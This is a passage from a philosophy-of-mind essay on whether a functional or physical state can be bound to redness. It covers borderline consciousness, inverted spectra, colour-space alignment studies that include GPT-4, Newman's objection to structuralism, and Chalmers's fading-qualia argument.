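A very faint red glow in a dark room still definitely looks some way to the person who sees it. *The Negative Semantic Argument* makes the same point about being half awake, which is also definitely like something.

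There may be no fact about whether a patch at the edge of vision looks red or orange, but that doesn't make it doubtful that the viewer is having an experience. Simon (2016), in *Vagueness and Zombies*, accepts that it can be vague whether an experience is a pain or a tickle, but points out that the question arises only if there is an experience of some sort. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness, when it's neither determinately true nor determinately false*, adds that people can imagine a speckled hen without imagining any particular number of speckles.

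Schwitzgebel uses "borderline consciousness" for a much stranger case, in which there is no fact about whether the patch looks any way at all. Porter's example doesn't clearly involve this. His thousand people are presumably awake and seeing other things, so person 569 definitely has a visual experience. It might be indeterminate whether that experience includes a flash of red, much as it is indeterminate how many speckles the imagined hen has. To get Schwitzgebel's case, Porter would need a creature for which the flash was the only possible experience.

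Mixing up these cases makes it look easier to answer Porter than it is. Another commenter suggested that the amount of redness could be a number between 0 and 1. For example:

$$r(N) = \frac{N-1}{999}$$

Person 1 then has no redness, person 569 has about 0.57 and person 1,000 has 1. Porter replies that each amount is still exact, so the binding has to give an exact value for every physical state. This formula does that, but so does its square, which gives the same values for persons 1 and 1,000 but about 0.32 for person 569. Degrees of redness also leave a sharp line at the bottom, though a less dramatic one. Person 2 has a redness of about 0.001, which is extremely faint but not borderline, and person 1 has none.

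### A line nobody can find

Perhaps there is an exact threshold, but nobody can know where it is. Some philosophers, such as Timothy Williamson, say this about all vague words. On their view, there is an exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, fixed in some complicated way by how people use the word. If "redness" works like that, there is a definite answer for each of the thousand people. But the threshold would then mark nothing special in nature, whereas Porter thinks the start of an experience is a real change for the person who has it.

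Others may think that consciousness begins with a sudden jump in nature, as when water freezes. Schwitzgebel points out that a close enough look reveals intermediate states even in freezing water. Many of water's properties also change together when it freezes, but the evidence from sleep, anaesthesia and infant development doesn't show that this always happens when consciousness begins. If consciousness jumped while memory, attention and planning hardly changed, the jump would make almost no difference to what a creature does. Functionalists in particular can't accept such a jump, because they define C by what it does.

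A smaller jump would avoid this difficulty. On what Schwitzgebel calls the Luminous Penny View, the first conscious creature has only a tiny speck of experience, as someone with one penny has only slightly more money than someone with none. Finding such a creature is hard. A lizard has complex vision, so if it sees anything consciously, it probably sees more than a single grey dot. Ants and snails also have senses too rich for so little experience. Continuing the search leads towards the view that very simple things, perhaps even thermostats, are conscious.

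### Neither conscious nor not conscious

Schwitzgebel thinks there are four options: nothing is conscious, everything is, there is a sharp line, or there are borderline cases. He rejects the first three. Most scientific theories tie consciousness to something that comes in degrees. In global workspace theories, for instance, information is conscious when many processes across the brain can use it, and "many" has no exact minimum. *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)* applies this to AI systems, where information might be available to some later processes but not others.

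The main objection is that nobody can conceive of a borderline experience. Schwitzgebel once felt this strongly, writing in *One Reason I'm Worried about My Concept* (2009) that he could picture a bottle hanging half out of a backpack but couldn't conceive of its being vague whether a state is conscious. People often compare consciousness to a light. *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, expresses the thought that even a dim light is definitely a light.

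Schwitzgebel now thinks it is unfair to demand that we imagine a borderline conscious state, because if we could imagine what it was definitely like, it wouldn't be borderline. He compares someone who makes this demand to a pupil who rejects imaginary numbers because nobody can count 3i sheep.

In a more careful version of the objection, Simon argues that for any borderline case, some description will show a competent speaker why it is borderline. For example, a speaker who is told that a man is 5'10" can see why he is a borderline case of "tall". But any physical or functional description of a supposed borderline experience could conceivably fit a zombie, which definitely has no experience. So no such description shows why the case is borderline, and Simon argues that other descriptions, such as "slowly falling asleep", fail too. The philosopher Michael Antony similarly argues that we can't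 arrange cases in a series from unconscious to conscious as we can arrange heads by their amount of hair.

Schwitzgebel replies that both arguments may show only that people have a poor grasp of consciousness. People in 1500 had a poor grasp of what gold and life were but could still refer to them. When we understand something that poorly, its boundary can seem sharp even if it isn't. This is a fair answer, but it gives no positive idea of what a borderline experience would be, and Schwitzgebel admits that he has little to offer there. He argues by ruling out the alternatives, and that step assumes that consciousness has a graded basis. Porter can instead start from the claim that experience has no borderline cases and conclude that its basis isn't graded.

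Michael Tye earlier defended the view that consciousness is vague, according to *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021). He now thinks both that consciousness must be vague if it depends on ordinary brain states and that nobody can conceive of borderline cases. To reconcile these claims, he proposes a sharp property, consciousness\*, which all matter has. It can still be vague whether matter with this property has the arrangement that makes an animal conscious. Schwitzgebel objects that this adds a new basic property to nature, and that Antony and Simon could still object to the borderline animals.

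If Schwitzgebel is right, a binding doesn't need an exact cut-off. With $\nabla$ for "it is indeterminate whether", it needs only this, in addition to matching the clear cases:

$$\nabla(S \text{ is in } C) \leftrightarrow \nabla(S \text{ has redness})$$

Person 569 can then be a borderline case of both. Porter could ask who the first borderline person is, but the same question arises about the first borderline bald man. People who think baldness is vague usually answer that the borderline region has no exact edge either.

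### Tomasik and Johnson on definitions

Brian Tomasik, a co-founder of the Foundational Research Institute, which studied how to reduce suffering, thinks the boundaries of consciousness are partly "up to us to define". He compares asking whether a digital mind is really conscious with asking whether a rock that people eat on is really a table. On this view, once we know what person 569's molecules are doing and what the person will say and remember, we only have to decide whether to call that state a flash of red.

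In 2017 Mike Johnson, of the Qualia Research Institute, criticised Tomasik for leaving people no way to settle disagreements. Tomasik believes that many animals suffer, while the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also takes a computational view of the mind, is confident that animals aren't conscious. If there is no fact about what suffering is, neither of them can be wrong. Tomasik hopes that views will converge as people weigh cognitive science, empathy and principles against discrimination, as they do when choosing a definition of justice. Johnson replies that views can't converge on the truth unless there is one. He prefers to assume that a mathematical object can represent any experience exactly.

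Max Daniel, then the institute's executive director, answered that people can talk about tables without an exact definition. Johnson thought this worked only in familiar settings, and not when people discuss suffering in simulated brains or video game characters.

Johnson is right that Tomasik can't treat the disputed cases as having answers we haven't found yet. But some disagreements could have no answer, inconvenient as that would be, and the clear cases don't depend on convention even if the boundary does. Someone with a broken leg is in pain on any sensible definition. It is harder to accept that other people's choice of words could settle whether person 569 saw red. Tomasik can say that the choice settles only what we call the person's state, and that the person's own reports may be just as uncertain. That reply is reasonable if redness is nothing more than such processes, which Johnson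 and Porter deny.

### Basic laws about large collections

Suppose functionalists somehow found an exact and well-motivated cut-off for C. Dualists who connect C to redness by a basic law would still have a problem, as Schaffer (2020), in *Naturalistic Dualism and the Problem of the Physical Correlate*, argues. Adapted to redness, the law would be:

$$\text{It is a basic law that } \forall x\,(Cx \rightarrow Rx)$$

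Here $Cx$ means that $x$ is in C, and $Rx$ means that $x$ has redness. Schaffer builds on Smart's doubt about basic laws that involve billions of neurons. Schaffer says that whatever goes on the left must be simple enough for a basic law and must also accompany experiences in humans. He argues that nothing meets both conditions.

This is different from Porter's complaint about vagueness. Take a toy region with 20 molecules, and suppose that redness occurs exactly when at least ten are active. The rule is perfectly precise, but 616,666 different combinations of active molecules satisfy it. We can write the law with a summary such as "at least ten in this region", which isn't a basic physical property, or we can list the combinations:

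$$(P_1 \lor P_2 \lor \dots \lor P_{616{,}666})\,x \rightarrow Rx$$

The second version mentions only molecules, and a real version could mention only particles, but it joins a huge number of arrangements with "or". Schaffer thinks neither version looks like a basic law. He compares them to John von Neumann's interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which physical states change in a special way when someone makes a measurement. Critics objected that "measurement" was too vague and too high-level for a basic law, and making it precise would have met only the first objection.

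Schaffer considers several ways dualists could respond. They could posit a separate law for each arrangement, but then the toy region alone would need 616,666 laws, and it would be a coincidence that they all led to redness. They could say that single electrons have simple experiences, but explaining human redness would then require further laws about how these experiences combine, and those laws would again involve complex states. Chalmers's suggestion that the basic laws concern information faces a similar difficulty, because the informational properties that go with human experience are complicated patterns, not single bits. Schaffer quotes William Seager's remark that this is like making "being a telephone" a fundamental feature of the world.

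This doesn't prove that a complex basic law is impossible. Physicists learned what basic laws look like by studying matter, and a law about experience might be an exception. But dualists like Chalmers say their view fits easily with science, and Schaffer shows that it would need a kind of law unlike any that science has found. His argument doesn't count against C itself. He thinks functional states are the best correlates of experience, and prefers to say that experience depends on them in the way that being alive depends on chemistry. Complex states are normal on both sides of that kind of dependence, and an identity between redness and C doesn't need a simple C either. Schaffer concedes that his view still needs a compact account of which states go with which experiences, and nobody has one.

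### Neurons have unclear edges too

Porter named his argument after functionalism but accepts that it applies to any materialist theory that identifies experiences with large-scale physical processes, such as Smart's identity theory. If redness is a certain pattern of neural firing, we still have to say how many neurons must fire and what counts as firing. We also have to say what counts as a neuron, and there is no particular atom whose loss stops a cell from being one.

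Porter said he had never seen the argument in the philosophical literature, but Antony had published a closely related one in *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2006). Antony argued that if our concept of a conscious state is sharp and correct, then the common versions of the identity theory, functionalism and dualism are false, because they all appeal to complex physical or functional properties.

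People who insist on an exact boundary must therefore look for something exact in physics, as Porter does with quantum entanglement, or say that everything is conscious. Even saying that everything is conscious may not be enough, because if every electron is conscious, we can still ask which collections of electrons are. Schwitzgebel notes that the only way to avoid drawing a line is to count every collection as conscious, however scattered, and then each particle in a person's body belongs to something like $10^{10^{79}}$ conscious systems.

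Functionalists have one small advantage over people who bind redness to neurons. Engineers can design a digital device so that it almost never enters a state between two rows of its table, whereas nobody designed neurons to avoid borderline states. Porter doesn't accept "almost never" as good enough, but he would have to reject it for neurons too, so his argument gives no reason to bind redness to brain tissue instead of a computation.

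## Why the state is bound to redness and not to greenness

Even if C has a clear enough boundary and everyone in C is having some colour experience, anyone proposing a binding still has to explain why that experience is redness. In 1690 John Locke imagined that a violet might produce in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produced in another's, and vice versa. Both men would have learned to call violets "blue" and marigolds "yellow", and would sort flowers the same way. Locke thought they could never discover the difference, because one man's mind couldn't pass into the other's body. He guessed, though, that people's ideas were mostly alike.

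Allen's *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* gives the usual modern version of the inverted spectrum, in which tomatoes look to one person the way fresh grass looks to another, and vice versa. Call these people Ruth and Greta. When they look at a tomato, Ruth experiences redness and Greta experiences greenness, but both say "red", and both think the tomato looks more like an orange than like a lettuce.

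Block and Fodor used the inverted spectrum against functionalism in 1972. If both women are in C, Greta is a counterexample to the claim that whatever is in C has redness. Binding C to greenness instead would make Ruth the counterexample. As with zombies, the mere possibility of Greta would refute only an identity claim, and she would have to exist to refute a psychophysical law too. But Greta is easier to believe in than a zombie, because her visual experience is as rich as anyone's.

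Sydney Shoemaker accepted in the 1970s that spectra could be inverted, but tried to save as much of functionalism as he could. He argued that functional roles can define what it is for two experiences to be alike or different in quality, but not which quality either has. On this view, being in C guarantees a colour experience with the right similarities to others, but leaves open whether it is redness. Shoemaker also argued that if somebody's colours swapped overnight, they would notice that the grass looked red. If one person's experience can change like that, it's hard to see why two people couldn't differ in the same way from birth.

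In 1990 Block described the reverse case, in which the quality of an experience stays the same while what it represents changes. On Inverted Earth, the sky is yellow and the inhabitants call yellow "blue". A traveller arrives wearing colour-inverting lenses without knowing it, so the sky looks blue, as it did at home. Block argued that after enough years the traveller's visual state on seeing the sky would come to represent yellow, as the inhabitants' states do, but the sky would still look blue. This is a problem for Tye's kind of tracking account, which identifies the quality with what the state represents. Dretske has an easier reply, because on his account what a state represents depends on what it evolved to indicate, and a few decades on Inverted Earth don't change that.

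### Four hues in a ring

Whether Ruth and Greta could really match depends on the shape of the quality space. Put red, yellow, green and blue in a ring, in that order, with a distance of 1 between neighbours and 2 between opposites. A rearrangement $\sigma$ of the hues is a symmetry if it leaves every distance unchanged:

$$d(\sigma(x), \sigma(y)) = d(x, y)$$

Eight of the 24 possible rearrangements preserve which hues are more alike. We can leave the hues alone or turn the ring by one, two or three places. We can swap red with green, or yellow with blue. We can also make two swaps at once, red with yellow and green with blue, or red with blue and yellow with green. If Greta's hues were related to Ruth's by any of these rearrangements, the two women would agree on every question about which hues were more alike.

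Now make the ring slightly uneven:

| Pair | Distance |
|---|---|
| red–yellow | 1.0 |
| yellow–green | 1.1 |
| green–blue | 1.2 |
| blue–red | 1.3 |
| red–green, yellow–blue | 2.0 |

Only red and yellow are 1.0 apart, so a symmetry has to map that pair to itself. The same goes for yellow and green, the only pair 1.1 apart. Yellow belongs to both pairs, so it has to stay where it is, and therefore so do red, green and blue. The original arrangement is now the only one that preserves all the distances, and "the hue that is 1.0 from one neighbour and 1.3 from the other" describes only red.

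A functionalist who defines redness by its position among the colours therefore needs the arrangement of colours to be asymmetrical. MacAdam's trouble with his folded paper suggests that the arrangement is irregular, but some irregular shapes still have symmetries.

### Which inversions human colours allow

The vision scientist Stephen Palmer looked for the remaining symmetries in *Color, Consciousness, and the Isomorphism Constraint* (1999). He found that a literal inversion of the spectrum, with the rainbow reversed, would be detectable. Lightness is one obstacle to swapping hues freely. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so anyone who swaps yellow and blue has to swap light and dark as well. Palmer found three transformations that might escape detection:

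- swapping red with green and leaving everything else alone
- swapping yellow with blue and black with white
- making all three swaps at once.

Even these may fail if colour categories count as part of the structure. English has a basic word for light red, "pink", but none for light green. If that is an accident of culture, Greta could have learned "pink" as the name for what she experiences as pale green. But if pink forms a category because of how it looks, her pale green should not stand out for her the way pink does for Ruth.

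The philosopher C. L. Hardin thought the asymmetries exclude every inversion, and he collected examples of them in *Color for Philosophers* (1988) and later work. People can distinguish more shades between red and blue than between green and blue. Darkened yellow turns into brown or olive, which look like different colours, whereas darkened blue still looks blue. Reds and yellows seem warm, and greens and blues seem cool.

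The warmth of red is the weakest of these examples, since people may have learned it from fire, in which case Greta would have learned to call her greenness warm. The number of shades is better evidence, because an experimenter can measure it without asking what anything looks like. If Greta's experiences were Ruth's with red and green swapped, she would distinguish fewer shades than Ruth between "red" and "blue", and careful testing would reveal the swap.

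Hardin's argument makes an undetectable swap of *our* colours unlikely. It doesn't exclude a person whose greenness shades into blueness through as many steps as Ruth's redness does, or someone with qualities that nobody else has, arranged in the same lopsided pattern. Palmer accepted a limit of this kind, which he called the isomorphism constraint. Behaviour can reveal whether two people's experiences are related in the same way, but not what the experiences are like apart from those relations.

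### What an inverted twin could do

Chalmers's version, in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), starts with a twin physically identical to the original person but with redness and blueness swapped. Group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, helps work out what the twin's mind would have to be like.

As a toy model, treat an experience as three numbers, for its amounts of redness, greenness and blueness. There are six ways to rearrange the three channels, counting the one that changes nothing. Let $g$ be a rearrangement, $x$ an experience and $f$ a mental operation, such as imagining the scene in grey. If the twins are to go on matching, it can't matter whether the rearrangement comes before the operation or after it:

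$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$$

Mathematicians call an operation like this equivariant. Imagining the scene in grey passes the test, but saying "red" whenever redness is the strongest channel fails it, because the twin would then call tomatoes blue.

The twin still calls tomatoes red, and can do so by comparing the colour in view with the remembered colour of tomatoes. If we consider only pure colours, there are nine possible pairs of seen and remembered colours, of which three match and six differ. Rearranging the channels can turn any matching pair into any other matching pair, and any differing pair into any other differing pair, but it can't turn a matching pair into a differing one or the reverse. So what the twins say can depend on whether the colours match, but not on which quality the matching colours share.

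Both people are now asked to imagine red things turning green, green things turning blue and blue things turning red. The original changes redness to greenness, greenness to blueness and blueness to redness. For the twin, red things have blueness and blue things have redness, so the twin follows the same instruction by changing blueness to greenness, greenness to redness and redness to blueness, which is the opposite rotation. Both think they have done what they were told, and neither says anything to suggest otherwise.

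The difference between the twins is therefore very hard to detect. One person can imagine a red wall beside a blue one and notice that they differ, but nobody could compare the original's experience with the twin's in this way. Even if a surgeon joined their brains, the reports would depend on physical states that are the same in both. (If Greta's brain differs physically from Ruth's, joining them might produce a different result.) A sceptic may suspect that we believe in the difference only because we imagine an onlooker who can see into both minds. Believers in the inverted twin can answer that a difference may exist even if nobody can report it. The mathematics is compatible with both views. It also doesn't describe human colours exactly, since they aren't three interchangeable channels.

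### Matching colours without their names

Researchers have usually compared two people's colour spaces by checking whether the distance between red and green for one person resembles the distance between red and green for the other. This pairs the experiences that a red patch causes in both people, and so takes for granted that they correspond. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my “red” your “red”?*, drop that assumption. Their method has five steps:

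1. Ask many people how different pairs of colours look.
2. For each of two groups, place the colours as points in a space so that the distances between points fit the ratings as closely as possible. Record the distances in tables $D$ and $D'$.
3. Remove the colour names.
4. Look for the matching between the two sets of points that best preserves the distances within each set.
5. Put the names back and count how many colours match themselves.

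The fourth step uses Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport. Imagine an equal pile of sand on each point of the first space, which someone has to carry to the points of the second so that each again receives an equal share. The number $\Gamma_{ik}$ is the amount that goes from point $i$ to point $k$. The best plan is the one with the lowest value of

$$\sum_{i,j,k,l} \left(D_{ij} - D'_{kl}\right)^2 \Gamma_{ik}\,\Gamma_{jl}$$

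A plan gets a penalty when it sends two points to places closer together or further apart than they were originally. This doesn't require measuring the distance between one group's red and another group's red, which nobody knows how to do.

The uneven ring of four hues makes a small example. Compare the ring with a copy of itself, and send the whole pile from each hue, a quarter of the sand, to a single destination. If we swap red and green, four of the distances between neighbours are wrong by 0.1 and the distances between opposites are unchanged. The sum counts each pair in both orders, so the cost is $8 \times 0.1^2 \times \frac{1}{4} \times \frac{1}{4} = 0.005$. Other plans compare like this:

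| Matching | Cost on the even ring | Cost on the uneven ring |
|---|---|---|
| Every hue to itself | 0 | 0 |
| Red and green swapped | 0 | 0.005 |
| Yellow and blue swapped | 0 | 0.025 |
| Red and yellow swapped | 0.5 | 0.325 |

On the even ring, the correct matching and an inverted one fit equally well. On the uneven ring, the correct matching fits better than the red–green swap, but by so little that errors of about 0.1 in the ratings could hide the difference. Whether the method can detect an inversion therefore depends on the quality of the data as well as the shape of the space.

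### What the matching found in people

Kawakita and colleagues used 93 colours, which form 4,371 pairs if each colour is also paired with itself. They tested 426 people with ordinary colour vision and 257 colour-blind people, most of whom probably had some red–green deficiency. On each trial, two coloured circles appeared for a quarter of a second, and the participant rated how different they looked. No participant could rate every pair, so the researchers pooled ratings from groups of 128 people and repeated each comparison with 20 random pairs of groups.

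This table gives the average percentage of colours whose correct partner was the most probable match, or among the three or five most probable.

| Groups compared | Best match | Among best 3 | Among best 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vision with ordinary vision | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Ordinary vision with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

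The last comparison failed even though the two groups' ratings were fairly similar overall. In the example the researchers show in detail, the correlation between the two groups' distances was 0.66. The failure was probably due to a local difference, since reds and greens lay close together for the colour-blind groups and far apart for the others. In simulations with correlations of about 0.7, the matching ranged from nearly perfect to no better than chance, so a high correlation doesn't show that two spaces have the same detailed structure.

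The successful comparisons give Hardin some support. If ordinary colour space had an exact red–green symmetry that also held among the 93 colours, we would expect the method to match red with green about as often as it matches red with red. But part of the irregularity may come from the choice of colours. A set with more pinks than pale greens, for example, would be lopsided even if the full space weren't.

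The results are also weak evidence about individuals, because pooling can hide a few people with unusual colour spaces. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that one person would have to make more than 4,000 judgments for a reliable comparison. Masafumi Oizumi, a senior researcher on the study, says in the University of Tokyo's press release *Is my red your red?* (2025) that the team couldn't draw conclusions about individual differences and was planning further work on them. Researchers have also tested children in Japan and China, using nine colours on a touch screen. About half of the three-year-olds managed the task, and children's similarity judgments were much like those of Japanese adults. This likeness makes it less likely that the structure simply comes from years of using colour words.

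Allen responds to press coverage that presented this group's research as the strongest evidence yet that people share the same colour experiences. He describes the group's hypothesis as saying that experiences are identical if and only if they have the same overall structure. Kawakita and colleagues are more careful in the published paper, where they treat matching structure as necessary for having the same qualities but say it may not be sufficient.

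According to Allen's article, even if sharing the whole structure is only necessary for sharing a colour quality, a difference in one place affects every other colour. A man who confuses red with green would then also fail to see blue as other people do. That might be true, but the failure to align the two groups is poor evidence for it, because confusion among reds and greens can spoil the best overall matching even if the blues look the same to everyone. A less strict structuralist could accept approximate similarity, as Berger does for people whose discriminations differ slightly.

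### The same structure in a language model

An earlier comparison makes it hard to treat structure as sufficient. In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023) asked two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to rate the similarity of pairs of the same 93 colours, given as text codes. Aligning GPT-4's ratings with those of people with ordinary colour vision matched 91.4% of the colours correctly, against 11.8% for GPT-3.5. The figure was 7.5% for colour-blind participants, and 5.4% and 4.3% for two standard formulas for colour distance, RGB and LAB. Chance was about 1.1%.

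The 2023 comparison averaged the ratings of all 426 participants, whereas the human comparisons used smaller groups, whose averages are noisier. The 91.4% therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 was more like people than people are like each other. Even so, GPT-4 reproduced the human structure much better than the colour-blind participants did. Nobody concludes from this that GPT-4 experienced redness and the colour-blind participants didn't, since it had presumably learned the structure from text by people who could see.

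More recent work looks at the numbers inside image models instead of asking for ratings. In *Beyond Color Geometry*, Igali and Shamoi (2026) compared eleven image encoders, programs that turn a picture into a list of numbers, with a model of how 2,496 people name colours. The model has 86 overlapping colour categories. Two encoders trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures matched it best, with a correlation of about 0.67, while the best of the others reached 0.58. After Igali and Shamoi controlled for ordinary colour distance, the leading encoders scored about 0.46 and the best of the rest 0.28.

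Igali and Shamoi also report that Wickramanayaka and Oizumi compared sixteen networks with human similarity judgments and found the closest match in CLIP, which learns from pictures with captions. Two CLIP encoders were among the eleven models Igali and Shamoi tested, and neither stood out. These results don't conflict, because the studies used different tests, but the ranking evidently depends on which relations among colours are measured. Anyone who thinks structure determines redness therefore has to say which relations make up that structure.

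### Creatures with symmetrical colour vision

Chalmers has a reply to Hardin that doesn't depend on human colour vision. Even if human colours have no symmetry, there could be creatures whose colours are symmetrical. We can suppose that they have the even ring of four hues, and that their brains treat red and green alike except in what causes them. One creature could then have redness where another has greenness, and no asymmetry would reveal the difference. A binding has to cover every system, so these creatures count against it as much as Greta would.

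Hardin's evidence is about humans, so it can't exclude creatures whose hues form an even ring. A structuralist might say that two such creatures have the same experiences, but each creature still sees four different hues, and its quality space alone doesn't settle which one is redness, because every position in the ring has the same relations to the rest. Similarly, the number $-1$ has two square roots, $i$ and $-i$, and swapping them throughout leaves ordinary algebra unchanged. They are still two different numbers, and mathematicians don't need to settle which one is "really" $i$.

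If qualities are like that, the symmetrical creatures have four hues, but there may be no answer to whether one of them is the redness that humans know. A functionalist could supply an answer by adding causes, so that redness is the hue strawberries produce, but this rules out an inverted pair by definition. A structuralist could instead add relations until the symmetry breaks. Kawakita and colleagues suggest comparing experiences across the senses, such as a colour with a musical tone, because an experience is easier to identify when more of its relations are known. This may work for humans, but Chalmers can always imagine a creature whose other senses are symmetrical too.

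Chalmers thinks these inversions are possible only in worlds with different laws of nature. He has a separate argument against their happening in our world, which involves qualities that "dance" back and forth.

### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman noticed a further problem with purely structural descriptions. Bertrand Russell had claimed that people know only the structure of the physical world beyond their perceptions. Newman replied that any collection with enough things in it can be given any structure, so if we claim only that some relation among the things has a given structure, we say little more than how many things there are. Russell admitted in a letter that Newman was right.

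We can give four pebbles the structure of the uneven ring by calling them red, yellow, green and blue and defining a "distance" that is 1.0 between red and yellow, 1.1 between yellow and green, and so on through the table. The pebbles then satisfy the structural description of the four hues wherever they lie, so if having that structure were enough for colour experience, the pebbles would have colour experience.

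We could exclude the pebbles by specifying that the relation is similarity between experiences, but the description would then no longer be purely structural, because it would assume that there are experiences. This also explains why GPT-4's result is unpersuasive. Its ratings form the same pattern as people's, but the pattern in people is interesting because they are comparing how things look to them. The alignment method receives only two tables of distances, so it can't show that both came from experiences.

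Functionalists can also require the relations to be causal. Their definitions of C already do this, since the Ramsey sentence keeps the word "causes". Pebbles don't cause one another to respond to light, so they fail for much the same reason that Putnam's rock does. This answers Newman's objection, but the problem of Greta returns. A causal description specifies what C does, and people who believe in inverted spectra already grant that Greta is in a state that does it.

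### Whether anything is left over

A structuralist about qualia replies that once we have listed everything redness resembles, everything it differs from and everything it does, we have said what redness is. Holger Lyre defends a view of this kind, which he calls neurophenomenal structuralism. Leibniz argued in a similar way against Samuel Clarke, a follower of Newton. He thought it made no sense to suppose that God might have created the whole universe a little further to the east, because everything in it would still be related to everything else in the same way. Likewise, a structuralist thinks it makes no sense to suppose that all of someone's qualia have changed while every relation among them stayed the same.

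The person in Shoemaker's overnight swap notices that grass no longer looks as they remember. This makes the case look like a counterexample, but the person is noticing only a relation between present and remembered experience. Dennett developed this point in 1988 by imagining a surgeon who could produce the same surprise either by crossing the signals for red and green or by altering the victim's memories of how things used to look. The victim would be equally shocked in both cases and couldn't tell which had happened. Dennett took this as a reason to doubt that there was a private quality for the person to be right or wrong about. Someone who believes in the quality can reply that memory is fallible, and that being unable to tell two histories apart doesn't make them the same.

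McDermott goes further and claims that his theory makes spectrum inversion logically impossible. His argument uses a mapping from physical states to representations, which he calls a decoding. Suppose that a certain cell fires quickly when Ruth sees red and slowly when she sees green, and that the corresponding cell in Greta does the reverse. McDermott would use a different decoding for each woman, under which both represent tomatoes as red. The apparent inversion is then a difference in how the two brains encode the same thing. This is a good answer to anyone who infers inverted qualities from reversed wiring, but it rules out inversion only if redness belongs to what a brain represents rather than to the physical state that represents it. Someone who believes that Greta's color qualities are inverted disputes that premise.

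If structuralists are right that redness is a position in a web of relations, and the web is irregular enough, C can determine that an experience is redness and not greenness, as a binding requires. But their view also implies that nothing about the look of red goes beyond its relations. Many people find this unbelievable when they look at a strawberry, because the red seems to be in the berry itself and not in how it differs from the leaves. Someone who trusts that impression has to say what else makes an experience redness, and the most natural candidate is the physical make-up of whatever is in the state.

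## Replacing neurons while the computation stays the same

Block's best-known case against functionalism, from 1978, suggests that physical make-up matters. He imagined giving each of the billion people in China a two-way radio and simple rules for which signals to send in response to those received. The radios connect the population to an artificial body. With the right rules, the population goes through the states in the table for a person's mind, and for an hour the body walks and talks as that person would. If the body looks at a strawberry while the population is in C, a computational binding implies that the population has redness. Block doubted that the population would have any experience apart from the separate experiences of its members.

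Shoemaker's *Absent Qualia Are Impossible* defends an answer he first gave in the 1970s. He argued that people know they have experiences because those experiences cause them to believe it. If a state without any quality could have all the same effects, nobody could tell by introspection whether their own states had qualities. People can tell, so Shoemaker concluded that whatever has the full causal role of an experience has some quality or other. Block's supporters can reply, much as Porter does about simulations, that the quality causes the belief in humans, while something else causes it in the population.

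Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, points out that it is just as strange that $10^{11}$ neurons should produce an experience, and yet they do. But he thinks comparing intuitions this way leads to a stand-off, so he offers an argument to break it.

### The principle of organisational invariance

Chalmers argues that any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious system has exactly the same kind of experience, whatever it is made of. He defines a functional organisation by its parts, their possible states and how those states depend on one another, much as he defines the structured automata in his reply to Putnam.

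A brain is organised at many levels. At a very coarse level, it consists of two hemispheres that affect each other. The principle concerns a level fine enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do and say, and Chalmers expects the level of neurons to be fine enough. The two systems must also be in corresponding states at the time. Otherwise a sleeping twin might count as having the same organisation as someone looking at a strawberry.

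Let $O(S)$ be the fine-grained organisation of a conscious system S, including the state each part is now in, and let $Q(S)$ be the qualities of its experience. With $\Box_N$ for "in every world with our laws of nature", the principle is:

$$\Box_N\,[\,O(S) = O(S') \rightarrow Q(S') = Q(S)\,]$$

The subscript makes this a psychophysical law rather than an identity, so Chalmers can accept that a population without experience is conceivable. Its conceivability is not evidence against the law, just as the conceivability of a world in which relativity is false is not evidence against relativity.

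### Fading qualia

Suppose that somebody is watching a basketball game in which the players wear bright red and yellow. Chalmers imagines replacing this person's neurons with silicon chips:

1. A chip replaces one neuron. Tiny converters turn the electrical and chemical signals that reach it into digital ones, and turn the chip's results back into signals that other neurons can use. The rest of the brain receives exactly what it would have received from the neuron.
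2. Another chip replaces a neighbouring neuron. The two chips can now exchange digital signals directly, so there is no need for converters between them.
3. The silicon region keeps growing, with converters only at its edges, until no neurons remain.

Each chip responds to its inputs as the neuron it replaced did, so the subject keeps praising the bright red uniforms. If the final system, called Robot, has no experience because silicon is the wrong material, then experience must have disappeared during the replacement, either suddenly or gradually.

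If the experience disappeared suddenly, replacing a single neuron would take the person from seeing a vivid scene to experiencing nothing. A surgeon could then turn the scene on and off by swapping that neuron and its chip back and forth. Chalmers thinks any point at which this happened would be arbitrary, and that the jump would be unlike anything in the known basic laws of nature, where small changes have small effects.

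Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, discusses an attempt by Sebastián and Martínez to make a sudden loss less strange. They suggest that the vividness of an experience, $H$, might obey an equation like this:

$$\dot H = LH + H^3 - H^5$$

Here $\dot H$ is the rate at which vividness changes, and $L$ increases with the number of active neurons. If $L$ is 0, vividness can settle at 1. As $L$ falls towards −0.25, this level falls to about 0.71. Below −0.25, vividness can settle only at 0, so a tiny further loss of neurons ends the experience. Mogensen objects that nobody has given a reason to think vividness follows such an equation. Even if it did, $H$ would pass through all the fainter values on its way down, so the experience would still fade, if only briefly.

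The other possibility is that redness fades gradually. Chalmers considers a system about halfway along, which he calls Joe. Where the original person saw bright red, Joe sees a tepid pink, and many shades that used to look different now look the same to him. The crowd's roar has become a distant rumble. But Joe functions just like the original person, so he says that the red is dazzling, describes fine differences between shades and complains about the noise. If judging is a matter of how his brain functions, he also judges that what he says is true. Joe is conscious and sensible in conversation, yet wrong about almost everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he rejects the assumption that led to it and concludes that Robot is conscious too.

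Chalmers allows that there could be a smooth series of cases from vivid experience to none, but he argues that Joe's place in it is implausible for a separate reason. His argument therefore differs from the ancient puzzle about heaps of sand, which relies on ignoring intermediate cases.

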